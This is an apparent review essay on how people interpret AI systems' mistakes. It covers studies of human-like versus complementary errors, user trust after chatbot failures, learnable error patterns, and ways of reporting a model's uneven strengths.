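A pupil's failure on an easy problem is much stronger evidence of weakness than a failure on a hard one, and success on a hard problem is stronger evidence of ability than success on an easy one. If people reason about machines in the same way, their expectations should fall more when a machine fails an easy problem and rise more when it solves a hard one.

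Dreyfuss and Raux tested both predictions with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. They measured human difficulty by giving the problems to adults online, and in August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82 per cent right, more than the average person, but it did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy. The model is long obsolete, so these figures don't show how well current models do at maths, but the experiment needed only a machine whose successes didn't follow human difficulty.

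About 900 people then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, after trying the problems themselves. Another 222 made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. Those who judged ChatGPT heard nothing about how people had done, yet they expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder. Their estimates fell from around 90 per cent on the easiest problems to around 65 per cent on the hardest. Their average estimate was 80 per cent, close to the true figure of 82, but they misjudged which problems ChatGPT had got wrong.

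To test the second prediction, the researchers showed each participant the machine's answer to one problem and asked again how they expected it to do on a different, hard one. The results imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on a hard problem lowered them by about 5 points less than a failure on an easy one, a fairly small difference in the predicted direction.

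As problems got harder, participants' estimates for people fell about twice as steeply as their estimates for ChatGPT. This might mean that participants projected only partly. Another possible reason, which Dreyfuss and Raux found, is that participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths than people in general, and even a good human solver's success rate falls less steeply. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, estimates for people fell about as steeply as those for ChatGPT.

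Projection gives people who know little about a machine a starting point, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not treat it as simply a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that language models usually do worse on tasks that people find harder, so a user who projects will often guess correctly which tasks a model is more likely to get wrong. Projection is most likely to mislead on tasks that people find easy, because the user sees no reason to check the answer.

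### Using a machine for everything or nothing

Projection can also lead people to use a machine for the wrong tasks. Suppose a firm sees an AI system do better than its staff on hard tasks. If the firm assumes that performance depends only on ability and on how hard a task is for humans, it will conclude that the system is more able than the staff and must also be better at easy tasks. A firm that sees the system do worse on easy tasks will conclude that it is also worse at hard ones and stop using it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under complete projection, a firm never settles on using the system for only one of the two kinds of task, even when that would be best. A firm that starts out pessimistic may never use the system, and so never see the evidence that would change its mind.

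In the experiment based on this argument, participants chose either a person or an AI system to solve each of 60 maths problems, and after each choice saw whether the chosen solver got it right. The researchers picked the problems so that people would solve 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66 per cent of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was a person for the easy problems and the AI system for the hard ones.

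One group was shown the system as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group was shown it as a "black box", with no human references. The system's record was the same in both versions. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent chose the AI system for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. Only 55 per cent of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent of the black-box group.

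These figures come from groups of only 59 and 58 people, so the difference in over-use is about 11 participants. In an earlier, larger sample, people also over-used the system less when it was presented as a black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they told the second sample that one kind was grade-school level and the other high-school level. The black-box framing also lowered people's expectations of the system overall, which alone would make them use it less. The effect remained after adjusting for initial expectations, but the experiment is better evidence that a human-like presentation can encourage over-use than that it does so by increasing projection.

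These participants lost little by over-using the system. Someone who chose it for the easy problems could expect 6.6 right answers out of ten instead of 7.8. With higher stakes, people might notice the difference sooner, or be more reluctant to rely on an unfamiliar system at all.

### Equally useless answers

Mistaken answers can also differ in how far they are from the question. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which brand of car seat to buy. If the chatbot explains whether to put the seat in the front or the back, it hasn't answered the question, but it's easy to see how it misunderstood. If it recommends a brand of baby food, the answer is just as useless and much stranger.

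Dreyfuss and Raux used real conversations from Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, to test how people react to this difference. Dewey compares a user's question with a stock of prepared questions and, if it finds a close enough match, shows the answer prepared for the matching question. People have checked all the answers in advance, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives a good answer to a question the user didn't ask.

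The researchers asked parents to rate how useful Dewey's failed answers were and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. The second rating comes close to measuring how human-like each mistake was. From these ratings they chose five pairs of conversations. In each pair, two users asked the same question in different words and Dewey gave equally useless answers, but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable than the other.

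In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each read three good answers and then two failures, which were reasonable for 451 of them and unreasonable for 454. Belief in Dewey's accuracy and trust in it fell in both groups, but belief in its accuracy fell 80 per cent more after unreasonable failures, and trust fell 75 per cent more. At the end, participants could choose a free link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. After reasonable failures, 49 per cent chose Dewey, compared with 39 per cent after unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of those who had read reasonable failures asked Dewey a question, compared with 1.3 per cent of those who had read unreasonable ones.

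The difference in links is fairly secure. The difference in later use is weaker evidence because the percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, but it is in the same direction and reflects what people did in their own time.

This experiment comes closer than the others to testing human-like mistakes at a fixed error rate. Everyone saw three successes and two failures, and the failures were equally useless. The conversations were real, so the researchers couldn't keep the wording of the users' questions the same. If some questions were less clear, readers may have partly blamed the user for the misunderstanding.

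Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people read too much into the stranger failures, because Dewey is usually accurate and its measure of similarity differs from people's. They are right about Dewey's overall quality, but a parent might also prefer the reasonable failure because it is more help in getting a useful answer next time, even if both answers are equally useless. Someone who asked about brands and got advice on fitting a car seat can see that the chatbot's answer was on the right subject, and might try again with "Which make of car seat is safest?" An answer about baby food gives much less idea of how to reword the question.

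### Bids for an error-prone tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected mistakes on easy tasks to discourage people from relying on an AI tool, but found no clear effect. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

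Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the descriptions themselves. A success earned 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because the bid didn't set the price, people had no reason to bid less than the chance was worth to them. Someone who thought they had an even chance of success and didn't mind the risk should have bid 25 cents.

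Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen failures on complex ones. But after rounding and statistical adjustment, Anthis and colleagues estimated the difference at one cent, which could easily have arisen by chance.

To explain this, they distinguish two features of a jagged frontier. *Alignment* is how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected. *Clarity* is how sure the user is about what the tool can and can't do. Alignment helps users reach clarity quickly, because they can generalise from a few examples, but they can also reach it through experience or by seeing an obvious pattern. Neither requires the tool to be human-like, as calculators show.

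The pattern of failures was easy to see in both versions of this experiment because the tasks ran from simple to complex or the reverse. When the five failures were on simple diagrams, for example, they fell in roughly one half of the series and the successes in the other. This would be an odd pattern of mistakes for a person, but it isn't confusing. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which failures come at random or depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in a label. They expect a hidden pattern to reduce use of the tool more than a visible but unexpected one.

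### Why the results differ

The null result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The margin of error was about two cents either way, and seeing two extra failures lowered bids by only two or three cents. Easy mistakes could therefore have changed bids as much as one extra failure did without the experiment detecting it. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about five cents.

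Bids were also not very sensitive to the tool's success rate. The rate was 90 per cent for the group that saw one failure and 50 per cent for the group that saw five, but the second group's average bid was only 6 cents lower. For someone indifferent to risk, that corresponds to a difference of 12 percentage points in the expected chance of success. Participants may have thought their own skill at writing descriptions mattered more than the tool's record, or they may have disliked gambling. In either case, small differences in what they thought of the tool would have had little effect on their bids.

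Average bids can also hide what people learn about when a tool fails. Suppose someone sees the tool fail on simple diagrams, works out the pattern, and then bids 15 cents for simple diagrams and 35 for complex ones. Their average bid is the same as if they had bid 25 cents for everything, even though they have learned much more than someone who did that. Researchers would have to analyze bids for simple and complex diagrams separately to detect this.

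The biggest difference from the experiment with laptops and jackets is probably that participants could see every failure. They learned whether each diagram had succeeded and saw a summary that included the error rate before they bid. Papenmeier and colleagues gave no such feedback, so people counted the mistakes they noticed and missed many on the harder sentences. If easy mistakes hurt a system's reputation mainly because people notice them, the effect should largely disappear when people see the full record.

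This doesn't explain the parenting experiment, where everyone could see that the answers were failures. The failures in that experiment differed in content, while the diagram experiment varied only which tasks failed. The parents had also seen just two failures, with no obvious rule to explain them, so they had more need to guess from how each one looked.

Stakes may matter too. Papenmeier and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, so a poor estimate did not reduce their pay, and the link to Dewey was free. Bidders for the diagram tool could lose part of a sum the researchers had given them. People might follow an impression when little is at stake and give more weight to the error rate when they could lose money. None of the experiments varied the stakes alone, so this is a guess.

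In a questionnaire about how useful they found AI in general, people who had seen failures on easy tasks became less positive relative to those who had seen failures on hard ones. The difference was small but statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that an unexpected pattern of failures may change people's beliefs about a tool without changing how much they will pay for it.

Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that AI systems can fail at simple things. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, which was one of 45 they made between conditions within these groups. They corrected for the number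 of comparisons, but the result still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

### A human-like appearance

Experiments with chatbots, voice assistants and robots often vary how human the machine seems rather than how human its mistakes are. A machine can have either trait without the other. For example, a chatbot with a name and a face can make mistakes that no person would.

In *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, Law, Følstad and van As (2022) varied how humanlike a chatbot seemed while keeping its failure the same. Their 251 participants asked a fictional bank's chatbot about loan interest rates, then asked how to apply for a loan, and then asked for an appointment with an adviser. Some talked to "Robin", which had a human picture and a friendly manner, and others to an "automated customer service agent" that used few words and no pleasantries.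 For some participants, the chatbot failed to understand the second question, asked them to reword it, and then either answered or failed again.

Repeated failure greatly reduced trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the chatbot's help with that question was only 1.4 for Robin and 1.3 for the plain version, compared with 5.6 and 4.8 when nothing went wrong. Low scores were to be expected because people never got the help, but overall trust also fell, from 5.3 to 3.5 for Robin and from 4.7 to 3.3 for the plain version. When the chatbot understood the second attempt, overall trust was only slightly lower than when nothing went wrong, and the difference was not significant.

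After the first question, people trusted the chatbot more with Robin's appearance than in the plain version, but the appearance didn't significantly soften the effect of the failure. Trust on the third question was about the same in every group, so people who had seen the chatbot fail treated the failure as a limit on one kind of question and still trusted it on another.

The failure also made Robin seem less human. Participants rated its human-likeness 4.4 out of 7 when it made no mistakes, but 2.9 when it gave up on a simple question after two failed attempts. That was slightly below the 3.2 they gave the plain version that never failed.

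Earlier research had suggested that a human-like appearance helps preserve trust. Law and colleagues describe a series of experiments comparing traditional computers, human-like agents and people, in which trust fell less after a failure when the agent was more human-like. This matches *Almost Human* (2016) by de Visser and colleagues, who called the effect *trust resilience*. Law and colleagues think they may not have seen the effect because their short, text-only conversations were too weak a test of human-likeness. Another possibility is that human-likeness helps preserve trust after occasional wrong advice, but not when a chatbot can't help at all.

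Resilient trust isn't always desirable. If two systems make the same mistakes and people keep trusting the one with a face, their trust depends on a feature unrelated to its accuracy. The Morgan experiment suggests the same danger, since more people used the AI system where a person would have done better when it was presented as human-like.

### Wrong, irrelevant or no answer

In *Sorry, I Don't Understand …*, Zhang and Lee (2024) sorted the mistakes of Apple's voice assistant Siri by how they appear to a user. A *logical* error is a relevant but wrong answer, such as giving a 20 per cent tip on $437 as $98.60 instead of $87.40. A *semantic* error is an irrelevant answer, as when Siri responded to "Are you a robot?" by asking which app the user wanted to launch. A *syntactic* error is a failure to carry out the request at all, as when Siri asks the user to repeat a question.

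The study had 163 participants make 15 requests to Siri and rate their trust in it. Logical errors reduced trust the most. This seems at first to contradict the parenting experiment, because a person could easily get a tip wrong but would rarely answer a question about being a robot by offering to launch an app.

Both results could be right. The useless answers in the parenting experiment couldn't mislead anyone about car seats, because they were about something else. Someone who trusted Siri's arithmetic would overpay by $11.20. People may be more forgiving of a strange, obvious mistake than of a plausible one that costs them money, at least once they have discovered it.

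The Siri study can't settle the matter, however, because the researchers classified whatever Siri said instead of assigning the errors, so different types of error may have come with different questions. A fair comparison would randomly assign participants to hear Siri respond to the same request to calculate a tip with a wrong amount, an irrelevant remark or a request to repeat the question.

### Liking, trust and compliance

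People can like a machine without trusting it, and can follow its instructions without liking or trusting it. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Mirnig and colleagues found that people liked a robot that made mistakes more than one that made none, but didn't rate the two differently for intelligence. An experiment that measures only whether people like a machine after a mistake therefore can't show whether they will rely on it appropriately.

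People may also keep complying with a robot when they trust it less. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem and colleagues (2015) compared people's reactions to a robot that worked properly and one that behaved erratically. People found the faulty robot less reliable and trustworthy, but they were about as willing to follow its odd requests. Their willingness did depend on whether they could undo the results. For example, someone might pour a drink for a robot they don't trust, because a wasted drink hardly matters, but refuse to give it a password.

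The laptop and jacket labels produced a similar but smaller gap. When the faultless classifier labelled the mixed sentences, people agreed with 89 per cent of the labels but later estimated that only 82 per cent had been correct. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people accepted some labels they doubted and later remembered the doubt. A company that used acceptance rates to measure how much users believe its system's suggestions would overestimate their belief.

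Even the choice to use a machine can be an ambiguous sign of trust. Nearly half of the parents who had seen reasonable failures picked the link to Dewey, but only about one in thirty of that group went on to ask it anything. They may have picked the link out of curiosity as much as trust.

### What makes a failure seem intelligible

In these experiments, people seem to understand a failure more easily when they can see how someone might have made the same mistake. In the car seat example, the wrong answer is still about the right subject, so a reader can imagine the misunderstanding. In the experiment with vague sentences, participants had struggled with the same cases themselves. When Papenmeier and colleagues asked why a classifier might have got sentences wrong, participants cited the difficulties they had met, such as missing context and features that laptops and jackets share.

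A failure can be intelligible without resembling a human mistake if it follows a visible rule. Someone who saw the diagram tool fail on every simple diagram could predict that it would fail on the next simple one, even without knowing why. Knowing how a system works can also make its failures intelligible. The baby-food answer looks absurd to a parent, but both the question and the answer concern the best brand of something for a baby. Someone who knew that Dewey matches questions by textual similarity might find the mistake understandable, and might leave out the word "brand" next time.

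People look for explanations in a machine's workings when a failure leaves them stuck. Law and colleagues asked participants what mattered most for trusting a bank's chatbot. The two groups whose second question never got an answer mentioned the chatbot's algorithms and other workings 14 and 25 times, compared with at most 5 times in any other group. One participant wrote that a chatbot doesn't understand anything that isn't "inside his algorithm". This is true, but it wouldn't help anyone guess which questions the chatbot can answer.

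People can also find a mistake understandable when their explanation for it is wrong. The researchers had chosen all eight mistakes by hand, without using a classifier. Some people blamed vague wording for the misplaced laptops and jackets, which was a sensible account of how a classifier might make such mistakes but not of how these ones arose.

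## Whether human-like mistakes help people work with machines

People can find a machine's mistakes understandable without making better decisions with its help. Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 80 right. If they get the same 20 wrong, all their answers are identical, so the machine adds nothing. If they never err on the same question, the machine is right on all 20 questions the person gets wrong.

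The pair gets all 100 questions right only if the person picks the correct answer on each of the 40 where the two disagree. A person who chose by coin toss would get 20 of those right on average, for a total of 80, the same as working alone.

| Errors in common | Disagreements | Always believing the wrong one | Tossing a coin | Believing the right one 60% of the time | Always believing the right one |
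|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 15 | 10 | 75 | 80 | 81 | 85 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 | 80 | 83 | 96 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 84 | 100 |

If the person keeps every answer on which the two agree, then

final accuracy = average accuracy of the two + (*r* − ½) × share of disagreements

where *r* is how often the person believes the right one when they disagree. Complementarity supplies the disagreements, but they help only if *r* is above a half. With no errors in common and an *r* of 0.4, the person would drop to 76.

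Human-like errors could still be preferable if they made people much better at knowing whom to believe. The final score is 84 when the machine shares 15 errors with the person and *r* is 0.9, the same as when it shares none and *r* is 0.6.

### Advisers with equal accuracy

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested this with their artificial advisers. The human-like adviser made mistakes on the cases where people did worst, the reversed adviser made them on the cases where people did best, and a third made them at random. Of the 901 participants, 305 supplied the judgments used to build the advisers. The other 596 each worked with one adviser to judge ages, predict reoffending or predict whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their date again.

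Participants gave a first answer, saw the adviser's answer and then gave a final one. After each of the first 25 cases, they found out whether they and the adviser had been right, so they could learn where the adviser went wrong. For the next 25 they got no feedback, but gained 10 cents for every right answer and lost 10 cents for every wrong one. The advisers in each comparison were equally accurate. In some comparisons they were right 84 per cent of the time, and in others as often as a majority vote of people, which was right 76 per cent of the time for ages, 60 per cent for reoffending and 64 per cent for dating.

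On five-point scales, participants rated the human-like adviser 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable than the reversed one. They also thought it was 6 percentage points more accurate. But compared with random errors, human-like errors significantly affected only predictability, while reversed errors lowered all three ratings. For usefulness and perceived accuracy, then, the experiment shows that failing on easy cases hurt an adviser's ratings, not that failing as people do improved them. This fits Kahneman's test, which a machine passes if it avoids absurd mistakes.

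The table shows what people did with the advice. The last two columns are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Adviser's errors | Advice contradicted the first answer | People switched when it did | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Reversed | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

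People took advice that contradicted their answers 17 percentage points more often from the human-like adviser than from the reversed one. They took more of the human-like adviser's bad advice as well as its good advice. The reversed adviser still changed more answers overall because it contradicted people more than twice as often.

Figures from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to tell good advice from bad when the adviser's mistakes are like their own, although the researchers saw no evidence of an effect. With the reversed adviser, participants took good advice three times as readily as bad, and the gap between the two was significantly larger than with an adviser that made random errors. This makes sense because the reversed adviser gave bad advice only on cases that nearly everyone gets right, where people had good reason to stick to their answer.

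Final accuracy was slightly higher with the reversed adviser, though the difference was only just significant. Participants' first answers were right about 63 per cent of the time. After advice, they were right about 70 per cent of the time with the human-like adviser and 73 per cent with the reversed one. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests they would have reached about 82 and 98 per cent if they had always known whom to believe. So people came closer to the best possible score with the human-like adviser mainly because that score was lower.

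On the same rough figures, *r* was about 0.52 with the human-like adviser and 0.56 with the reversed one, both close to chance. Likeness therefore did not raise *r*, which it needed to do to make up for fewer disagreements. Participants would have done better, scoring about 75 per cent, if they had copied either adviser every time.

The difference in how often people switched may not reflect trust in the adviser. Participants may instead have judged each piece of advice by how plausible it seemed. At the lower level of accuracy, the human-like adviser was wrong exactly where most people were, so it always gave the majority answer. Anyone it contradicted was in a minority and may already have had doubts. The reversed adviser more often contradicted what most people believed. Researchers could test between these explanations by giving everyone identical advice in the second half of the experiment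 after showing them different patterns of error in the first.

The reversed adviser's errors follow a pattern, so in principle people could keep their own answer when a case is obvious and otherwise take the advice. Yet participants rated this adviser the least predictable, possibly because a case most people get right doesn't always feel obvious, especially when predicting whether a stranger will commit a crime.

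### Errors that people can learn

People may do better when they can see the rule behind a machine's errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Participants could accept its judgment or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a right judgment earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only when Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

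The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants couldn't judge the objects themselves and there was no human pattern of mistakes for Marvin to match. Participants could do well only by learning Marvin's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong. The design therefore separates how learnable errors are from how human-like they are.

One participant's record shows them learning in stages that Marvin failed on small circles. After some losses, they stopped accepting its judgments of small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. Eventually they worked out that colour made no difference, and from then on they made the best choice every time.

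Participants earned more when a single description, such as "red squares", covered all the errors than when it took two, such as "red squares or small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. When Marvin made errors only on objects in the described group, participants improved with practice even if it sometimes got those objects right, although they learned less easily when it failed on only 70 per cent of them. When it failed on 85 per cent of the group and 15 per cent of other objects, only about half of participants chose the best action, and practice hardly helped.

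The payments may partly explain that last result. With a 15 per cent chance of error, participants earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent by accepting, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed outside the group. Participants who pressed the button to be safe gave up very little, so some may have understood the pattern but decided that accepting wasn't worth the risk.

The paper concludes that systems with the same accuracy can lead to different results for the people using them, but it doesn't give Marvin's accuracy in each version of the game. If all kinds of object were equally common and each feature had two values, Marvin would fail on a quarter of objects in the version with errors on red squares, and on half in the version with errors on red squares or small circles. Participants would then have had fewer chances to earn money in the second version, however well they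 had learned the rule.

Accuracy is less likely to explain the effect of consistency. If small circles are equally common, a system that fails on 70 per cent of them makes fewer mistakes than one that fails on all of them, yet participants found its errors harder to learn. But each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, though some of those people may have been trying and failing to learn the pattern. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn a simple, consistent and quite unhuman pattern of errors when they get immediate feedback, but weaker evidence of how much each property matters.

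What people have learned about a system's mistakes can also mislead them when the system is updated. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier research in which a more accurate version of a system could make people's results worse, because it made new errors where they had learned to trust it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marvin fails on small circles, which are 20 of every 100 objects. A user who knows this accepts the other 80 judgments and earns $3.20. An update fixes the small circles but makes Marvin fail on large squares, which are 10 of every 100. If the user carries on as before, they accept 70 right judgments and 10 wrong ones and earn only $1.20, even though the error rate has halved.

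### Guessing from a few answers

Someone who uses a language model rarely gets hundreds of similar cases with instant feedback, so they have to guess from a few answers what else the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make these guesses the *human generalization function*. If a model can answer university physics questions, a person might expect it to manage primary-school maths as well, but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

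A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions. In practice, people choose the questions based on what they believe the model can do. In Vafa and colleagues' example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model is at least as good on every question. But if users see it solve a hard calculus problem and conclude, as they might about a person, that it can do all mathematics, they will also give it single-variable problems, which it can't solve.

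Suppose there are 100 problems of each of the three kinds. Users give the first model only the arithmetic and get 100 right answers. They give the second model everything and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so its error rate on the work they give it is 33 per cent, compared with 0 for the first. Whether users are worse off with the second model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more, the weaker first model is more useful.

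To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's expectations about the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it probably would.

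They then trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). Using BERT in place of people, they scored eight models on how well people's expectations would fit each model's answers. A model scores well if people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The columns show how sure a user would need to be before relying on an answer. At 99 per cent, each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

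| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and still ranked first when the weight on wrong answers rose to 90 per cent. At 99 per cent it ranked last, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, ranked first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

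The figures only weakly support that conclusion. The gap between first and last place at 99 per cent is 0.013, from a sample of 500 question pairs. The score is also adjusted for how many questions each model gets wrong, so a model gets little credit at that level for making fewer mistakes. The score then mostly measures how much people would doubt the wrong answers, and people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on the questions each got wrong. If users rely on about 60 per cent of each model's wrong answers, a strong model that gets 20 questions in 100 wrong misleads them 12 times, while a weak one that gets 60 wrong misleads them 36 times.

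The study does show that people generalise in fairly regular ways and that a model can violate their expectations. Llama-2, for instance, worked out which position one footballer ended up playing after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle. People who had seen it solve the first became more confident that it would solve the second. But the models are old, and each person saw only one answer before revising their guess about another. Someone who had seen the model fail on a few such puzzles might have learned to check its answers.

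### Telling users where a system is weak

A developer could give users this information so that they don't have to discover it through harmful mistakes. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to describe a model's jagged frontier. For each task, they calculate how far the model's score is above or below the human average, in standard deviations of human scores. They cap the result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score can't dominate. A chart of these numbers is the model's *jaggedness profile*, and their standard deviation is its *jaggedness index*.

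The worked example uses only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above people on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below them on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above people on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, so its index was 0.91. It was less jagged because it improved more on the weaker task. A model equally far above people on every task would have an index of 0.

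The index depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. In the example, the mathematics score is relative to experts and the puzzle score is relative to people in general. Ordinary adults would do much worse than experts in the competition, so a comparison with them would probably raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score to the cap of 3 and its index to about 2.0.

The profile is more helpful to users than the index because it shows where the model is weak. Morris and colleagues suggest that it could help people adjust their expectations, and that practical skills such as writing and coding would mean more to them than psychological categories such as memory and reasoning. They also propose comparing the measured profile with the one users perceive. A large difference might mean that users can't make full use of the model's abilities, or that the benchmark doesn't resemble their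 work. The paper includes no user tests of these proposals.

The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar case in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), arguing that a system's value depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), he recommends that providers report performance by type of task so that each organisation can weight the results to match its own work. For example, a model that is right on 99 per cent of summaries and 81 per cent of calculations averages 90 per cent on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but a firm whose work is four-fifths calculations and one-fifth summaries should expect about 85 per cent.

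Even a breakdown of accuracy by task may be too coarse for users to know when to step in. Two models could both get 81 per cent of calculations right, with one failing only on calculations that involve dates and the other failing at random. A user could check all of the first model's date calculations, but wouldn't know which of the second model's answers to check. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases, based on what its developers found in testing.

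Researchers still know little about how well people learn the error patterns of current systems, so the follow-up that Anthis and colleagues proposed would be useful. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper published in July, says that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Which errors a designer should want

A designer should want complementary errors when there is a reliable way to settle disagreements. If a person and a machine never make the same mistake, every mistake either one makes produces a disagreement, which someone can investigate. If they make the same 20 mistakes on 100 questions, they agree on every answer and nobody has reason to check. Shared errors are therefore especially dangerous where a missed mistake would do serious harm and getting a second opinion is practical. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also mention systems that make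 the decision themselves when their confidence is high and otherwise pass the case to a person. Complementary errors can then help without the person having to judge each piece of advice.

Errors that users can learn to predict suit people who use the same system every day, find out quickly when it is wrong and can describe its weak spots in a few words. For them, it hardly matters whether a human would make the same mistakes. Because they rely on the error pattern, the designer has to warn them when an update changes it.

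The case for human-like errors is strongest when users have no time to learn a system's weaknesses. Someone who consults it once can't discover that it fails on small circles, but they may reasonably take extra care with a question they find hard. This works only if the system is reliable on easy questions and the user has some way to check the hard ones. Getting people to accept more advice helps when the adviser is much better than they are, as when one that predicts reoffending correctly 84 per cent of the time advises people who are right 59 per cent of the time. It does harm when the advice is worse than their own judgment.

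Designers also have to ask whose errors a system's errors should resemble. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) found that people's confidence varied widely on almost all of ten pictures from an existing collection. A system that errs where most people do might therefore complement a specialist who finds those cases easy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who recruited members of the public, suggest repeating their experiment with professionals such as judges.

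A designer with several equally accurate models can choose the one whose errors best suit the people using it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that a designer with only one model can still choose when to show its advice. If their more accurate reversed adviser had given no advice on the 8 easy cases it got wrong, all the advice people saw would have been right, and most people would have got those 8 cases right without help. However, real models rarely make all their errors on cases people find easy, and the designer would need to know in advance which cases those are.
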